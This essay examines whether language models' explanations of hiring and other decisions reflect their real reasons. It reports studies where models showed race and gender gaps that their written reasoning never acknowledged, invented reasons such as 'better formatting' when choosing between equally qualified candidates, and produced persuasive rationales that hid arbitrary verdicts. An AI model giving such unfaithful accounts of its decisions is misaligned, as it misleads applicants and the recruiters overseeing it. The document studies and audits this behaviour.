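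It is dangerous to reward an explanation for how it reads without checking whether it gives the model's actual reason, but this is no reason to leave explanations untrained. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could reward explanations that help others predict the model's behaviour, which a model could not earn just by sounding respectable. In their analysis of successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, explanations may have become more faithful during the later stages of training.

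### Does a useful explanation have to mirror the computation?

Researchers now disagree about how much credit language models deserve for explaining decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers confuse three achievements: predicting a decision, writing a believable rationale for it, and explaining it, which means identifying what produced it. Success at the first two doesn't establish the third, because a good predictor followed by "a persuasive narrator" could achieve both without identifying what produced the decision.

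Wang's argument is about models that account for people's choices, such as whether to take a gamble, but it also applies to models that explain their own output. Wang says that anyone who claims to have an explanation should specify what it is supposed to have identified, and then show that it does better than a rationale from a narrator who knew only the outcome. Mayne and colleagues came close to that test when they swapped explanations between models. By Wang's standard, only the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points counts as evidence that models explain themselves, not the full score of 30 percent or more.

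Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt both the explanations and the tests. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of this claim, since a model with no special access should do no better than an outsider.

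Their criticism of the tests is more persuasive. If a tester changes a fact and removes a comma at the same time, the model may change its answer because of the comma, and the tester may wrongly attribute the new answer to the fact. Models sometimes keep the same answer after a tester deletes all the relevant information, because they fall back on what they learned in training. Testers can allow for the first problem by also making changes that shouldn't matter and seeing how often the answer changes. The second is harder to interpret, though Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer can itself be a sign of an unfaithful explanation.

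They propose treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. For example, the model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. It could also put the output of a more faithful method, such as a feature attribution, into plain words, with a check that it hasn't added or dropped anything. Meske and colleagues take a similar view, and would sometimes put what makes sense in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and drew mock-ups of suitable screens. This is some evidence of what users want, but they did not test whether such explanations improve decisions.

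Neither paper abandons faithfulness. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to existing methods, and Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That claim is in some tension with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, because an argument can be sound regardless of who or what produced it. If a model lists a fever, a cough and a shadow on the left lung as evidence of pneumonia, the doctor can check all three. As long as she reaches her own conclusion from these findings, it makes no difference to the patient whether they influenced the model's answer.

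The rejected applicant is in a different position because the decision has already been made and she wants to know what caused it. If the model marked her down for her career gap but the letter cites her lack of management experience, the letter may still give a good reason to reject her. But she could spend a year managing staff and be rejected again because of the gap.

A recruiter who makes the final decision can make a model's argument the real reason for it by relying on that argument, much as a judge can adopt a lawyer's argument. But if the model cites a lack of management experience, and the recruiter would have rejected the applicant even after learning that she had managed a team of twelve, then that lack was not his reason either.

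## Can an explanation make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled?

A decision is principled if the outcome would have been different without the stated reason and the decision maker treats that reason the same way in similar cases. Suppose an employer says it rejected an applicant because she has never managed staff. If the decision was principled, she would have got an interview if she had managed staff, and the employer would also have turned down similar applicants who hadn't.

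A reason can pass the first test but fail the second. The invented figures below describe 80 applicants who differ only in sex and management experience.

| | Interviewed without management experience | Interviewed with management experience |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Women | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A woman without management experience had a 20 percent chance of an interview. With that experience, she would have had an 80 percent chance. If the employer writes to her that it rejected her for lacking management experience, that explanation is probably accurate. But the employer overlooked the same shortcoming in 12 of 20 men. She can't discover this from her letter because the evidence is in other applicants' files.

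### One CV, two names

Researchers can compare like cases directly by showing a model the same CV under different names. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real CVs from information technology. They added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked several language models whether to interview the person. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

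With a simple prompt, the warnings worked, and interview rates hardly differed by race or gender. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 points.

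Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The passages about diversity on Meta's page might have explained this, but the gap remained after the researchers cut them. It also appeared when they used details from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only about the top 10 percent of candidates.

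The researchers searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined a scenario in which Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision on 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in any of them.

One of these CVs belonged to an IT specialist with a military background, an engineering degree and about 20 years' experience. The model accepted the candidate under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the candidate under the name Todd Baker. Both assessments praised the experience and leadership, and both listed the same kinds of concern: a military background might not suit a technology company, the CV could look more polished, and the technical skills might not be modern enough. The model concluded that Williams's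 core skills were "transferable", but that much the same concerns "might not put him in the top tier" in Baker's case.

A recruiter who read only Baker's assessment would see strengths and weaknesses weighed carefully, with nothing obviously false, and might well agree with it. But the concerns it raises applied equally to Williams, so they can't explain why the model treated the two differently.

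This pair doesn't prove that race or gender decided Baker's case. Models can change a borderline answer after any small change to the prompt, and some of the 63 reversals may have happened that way. In those cases there was no racial influence to mention in the reasoning. The overall gap is stronger evidence, since random reversals would go in both directions about equally often. The tests also mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in real hiring could be larger or smaller.

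### Do newer models do better?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Across all pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers.

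No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Some showed no clear gap, and the rest favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. The results for gender were similar, with most of the later models favouring women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

The newer result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.4-mini would do with a realistic prompt, or what reasons it would give. The models answered in one word, and the prompt didn't describe the company's culture or set a limit on interviews. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under simple conditions.

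Newer models don't always favour minorities either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names, but the researchers added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering that suggested a candidate's ethnicity and gender. The models generally favoured the versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian candidates. Some of the activities, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way.

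Tan and colleagues also tested whether asking for a rationale changes the bias, by running each task with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the answer. With the explanation, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two CVs, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored candidates for a shortlist. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and neither direction was significantly more common. The paper warns that explanations "may amplify bias", which is true of some models but isn't supported as a general rule. An employer can't count on a request for reasons to make its decisions fairer.

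Who benefits may also depend on what the employer asks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. The estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions, which also contained more stereotypically male wording, such as "decisive" where the female version might have "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, they varied the wording and the name separately, testing four models in two recruiter roles each. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four.

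The models also wrote recommendations, which described women as warmer and men as more assertive. Most of that difference came from the models repeating words that the researchers had put in the CVs. A recruiter might mistake such a recommendation for a second opinion when it largely repeats the CV's description of the candidate.

### Reasons for a coin toss

A decision can be arbitrary without favouring any group. If a model picks one of two equally qualified candidates, any reason given for the choice will make it look deserved.

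Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, turn the idea of treating like cases alike into a formal test. They divide everything on a CV into facts that are relevant to the job and facts that aren't. Two rules follow:

- If one candidate has all the relevant qualifications of another and at least one more, the screener should prefer the first.
- If both have exactly the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal.

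These rules don't settle every comparison, such as whether a degree is worth more than three years' experience. But they let researchers create pairs with a known right answer without having to find out who would do the job best. Castleman and colleagues used language models to write CVs for real job advertisements, then added or removed qualifications. For the equal pairs, they reworded a CV and gave the two versions different signs of race and gender.

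The models were allowed to decline to choose. When two candidates for a software engineering job were equally qualified, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99 percent of the time, GPT-5 98 percent, Gemma 3 12B 37 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 18 percent. Some outputs described the candidates as equally qualified but then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The researchers found these cases by reading outputs and don't report how common they were.

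When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall, though GPT-5's choices were nearly balanced. Balanced choices can still be arbitrary. A model that picked at random between equal candidates would treat every group fairly on average, but it could give each rejected candidate an invented reason.

The models also made mistakes when the candidates differed only slightly. When one candidate had a single extra qualification, GPT-5 correctly chose that candidate in 83 to 90 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. Most of its mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reviews the case.

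### Same decision, different explanation

An employer may reject two people on equal terms but explain the rejections unequally. One might learn exactly what to improve while the other gets a single dismissive sentence. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) uses the term *explanation fairness* for whether people who receive the same decision get equally good explanations.

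Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompts in each pair differed only in signs of the person's identity, such as the name. Each prompt stated the decision, and five language models only had to explain it. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and how often they used words such as "might". The differences were highly significant on all eight.

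The test behind that result is too easy to pass. Veldanda measured the size of each difference but ignored its direction. Suppose a model explains the same rejection to the same person twice, once in 100 words and once in 120. The difference is 20 words, whichever came first. Such a difference can never be negative, so the average will be above zero whenever the texts vary at all. Even two sets of explanations for the same people could therefore pass the test.

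A study needs a baseline to separate bias from ordinary variation. Veldanda could have run each prompt twice, or swapped one name for another from the same group, but reports neither comparison. The models ran on a setting that reduces randomness, so repeated prompts should vary less, but replacing one White man's name with another's might still change the text.

Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest jobs for a candidate and measured the overlap between the top five suggestions in two lists, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a small check with eight CVs, the lists for the male and female versions of a CV differed no more than repeated answers to exactly the same prompt. The overlap was 0.527 between the male and female versions and 0.517 between the repeated answers. Without that comparison, the 0.527 might look like evidence of bias.

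Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are much smaller. Women's explanations were on average 17.3 words longer than men's. Muslims' explanations contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians', though this rests on only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities and White people differed in length by about two words, which was not significant. Four of the 25 comparisons in the main table passed the usual threshold for significance, where about one would be expected to pass by chance. The study is a reason to look for unequal explanations, but it doesn't establish that any group regularly gets worse ones.

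Veldanda then told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision with equal detail and respect. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. Veldanda suggests that the models may have learned the inequality in training, but the instructions would also be expected to have little effect if most of the differences were ordinary variation.

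Unequal explanations can matter even if the differences are random. Qwen3 32B sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and another several paragraphs about the same decision. The first person has much less information to use if she wants to contest the decision. An employer could prevent the worst cases by setting minimum content requirements for every rejection letter.

### Why people accept the reasons

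Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this by having 528 participants screen CVs alongside simulated language models that preferred candidates of particular races. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't measure how much written reasons add to a recommendation's influence.

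Other studies suggest that giving reasons can make mistakes harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues call this "adversarial helpfulness". Herrewijnen and colleagues add that expertise affects what people find plausible, since technical language may impress a layperson even if a doctor would spot the faulty reasoning. But doctors often followed wrong advice in the clinical experiments.

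People also invent reasons for their own choices. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found something similar in hiring. Participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one with more street experience and the other with more formal education. They tended to treat whichever strength the man had as more important. Each participant could give a sensible reason, because both strengths are useful to a police chief, but the candidates' gender biased which reason they chose.

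A recruiter who reads a model's reasons may therefore be a poor check on the model and prone to the same fault. Having recruiters record their own view before they see the model's would probably help, though they could still be biased in the same direction. These problems can arise without bad intentions, but an organisation that controls both a system and its explanations can also design the explanations to hide unfairness.

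### Deciding what counts beforehand

In Uhlmann and Cohen's study, the bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before they learned the candidates' gender, and so could not adjust the criteria to suit the man.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried a related method with language models that judged which of two summaries was better. The researchers first showed the models false labels about whether a language model or older software had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. In most of the tests, the two summaries said the same thing in different words, so the labels should have made no difference. The models reversed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time.

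Giving the models a list of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, hardly helped. They still reversed 76 to 82 percent of their verdicts. A stricter procedure reduced this to 5 to 22 percent. The model first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, without giving a verdict. It then had to score the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change.

The list of criteria even increased the models' bias towards padded summaries. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the models' preference shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points without the list. With the list, the shift was 9 to 14 points, perhaps because the models could count extra length as completeness. With fixed notes, it was at most 2 points.

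Some of this improvement follows from the design, because a label revealed after the notes are fixed has little chance to affect a verdict based only on the notes. The experiment also used small models and didn't involve hiring, and the paper gives no margins of error. If a model can see an applicant's name while it writes its notes, the name may influence them. An employer should therefore fix the criteria and their weights before reading any applications, and hide names until the notes are finished. It would still have to watch for clues like those Tan and colleagues found in hobbies and languages.

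### Swapping names and swapping verdicts

An employer can repeat Karvonen and Marks' test on its own software by changing the names on real applications. It should run each version several times, and also swap names within the same group, to see how much the answers vary when the group doesn't change. If the software recommends interviewing a Black woman in 6 of 20 runs under her own name and in 14 of 20 under several White men's names, she has good reason to demand a review.

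Small biases take many more cases to find. At the rates Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an employer would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2.12-point gap. A firm with 50 applicants would probably miss it. The software's vendor could run a test of that size, but it would have to use each customer's prompt, because adding a company description was enough to create a gap in Karvonen and Marks' tests.

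Swapping names also misses other clues to identity. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to CVs, some models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. They acknowledge that a college can suggest prestige and region as well as race. An employer could vary such details too, but only those it thought to test.

A recruiter can also ask the model to defend the opposite verdict. Veldanda requested explanations for both outcomes in every scenario and received all but four, which were missing because of technical failures. If a model can write an equally convincing case for interviewing Baker from the same CV, the recruiter knows that the original reasons don't settle the matter. This check takes little effort and may stop a recruiter from accepting the first argument that sounds reasonable.

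But the check is a poor test for bias. A fair decision on a borderline candidate will also have good arguments on both sides, and the arguments for a biased decision may be much stronger than those against it. A fluent argument for the opposite decision could also persuade a recruiter to reverse a correct one. The check is best used to find cases that need a closer look.

### Auditing the reasons

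An audit usually compares how often a system selects people from different groups. Auditors can also compare the factors that change a system's decisions with the reasons it writes for them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this second comparison for hiring, loans and university admissions. It tests many possible factors and reports those that have a significant effect on a model's decisions but that its written reasoning mostly omits. Because testing many factors produces some false alarms by chance, the method requires stronger evidence for each one. It could reveal influences nobody thought to look for, but only if the software suggests the right factors to test.

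An auditor could also start from the reasons in the rejection letters. For the employer in the opening example, the auditor would count how many applicants without management experience got interviews anyway, and would find 12 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. The letters alone would not be enough for this, because applicants who got interviews never received one. The employer also has to keep records of the shortcomings it overlooked.

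If an audit finds bias, better explanations won't remove it. Karvonen and Marks changed the models instead. They identified patterns in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender, then moved these to a neutral midpoint while the model read each CV. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. In one model, Gemma-3 12B, the change also raised the share of candidates accepted from 54 to 67 percent, so an employer would have to recheck its standards. Employers that rent a commercial model usually can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internals. It also doesn't make the written reasons more faithful.

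Some choices have no principled basis. If 30 equally qualified people apply for 20 interviews, any ranking of them will be arbitrary. The employer could interview all 30, or draw lots and tell the other ten that it did. The French university lotteries had no legal basis, so an employer would first need to check that it may draw lots. A rejected applicant might find it hard to accept that she was equally qualified and lost a draw, but the explanation would not lead her to spend a year correcting a fault she didn't have.
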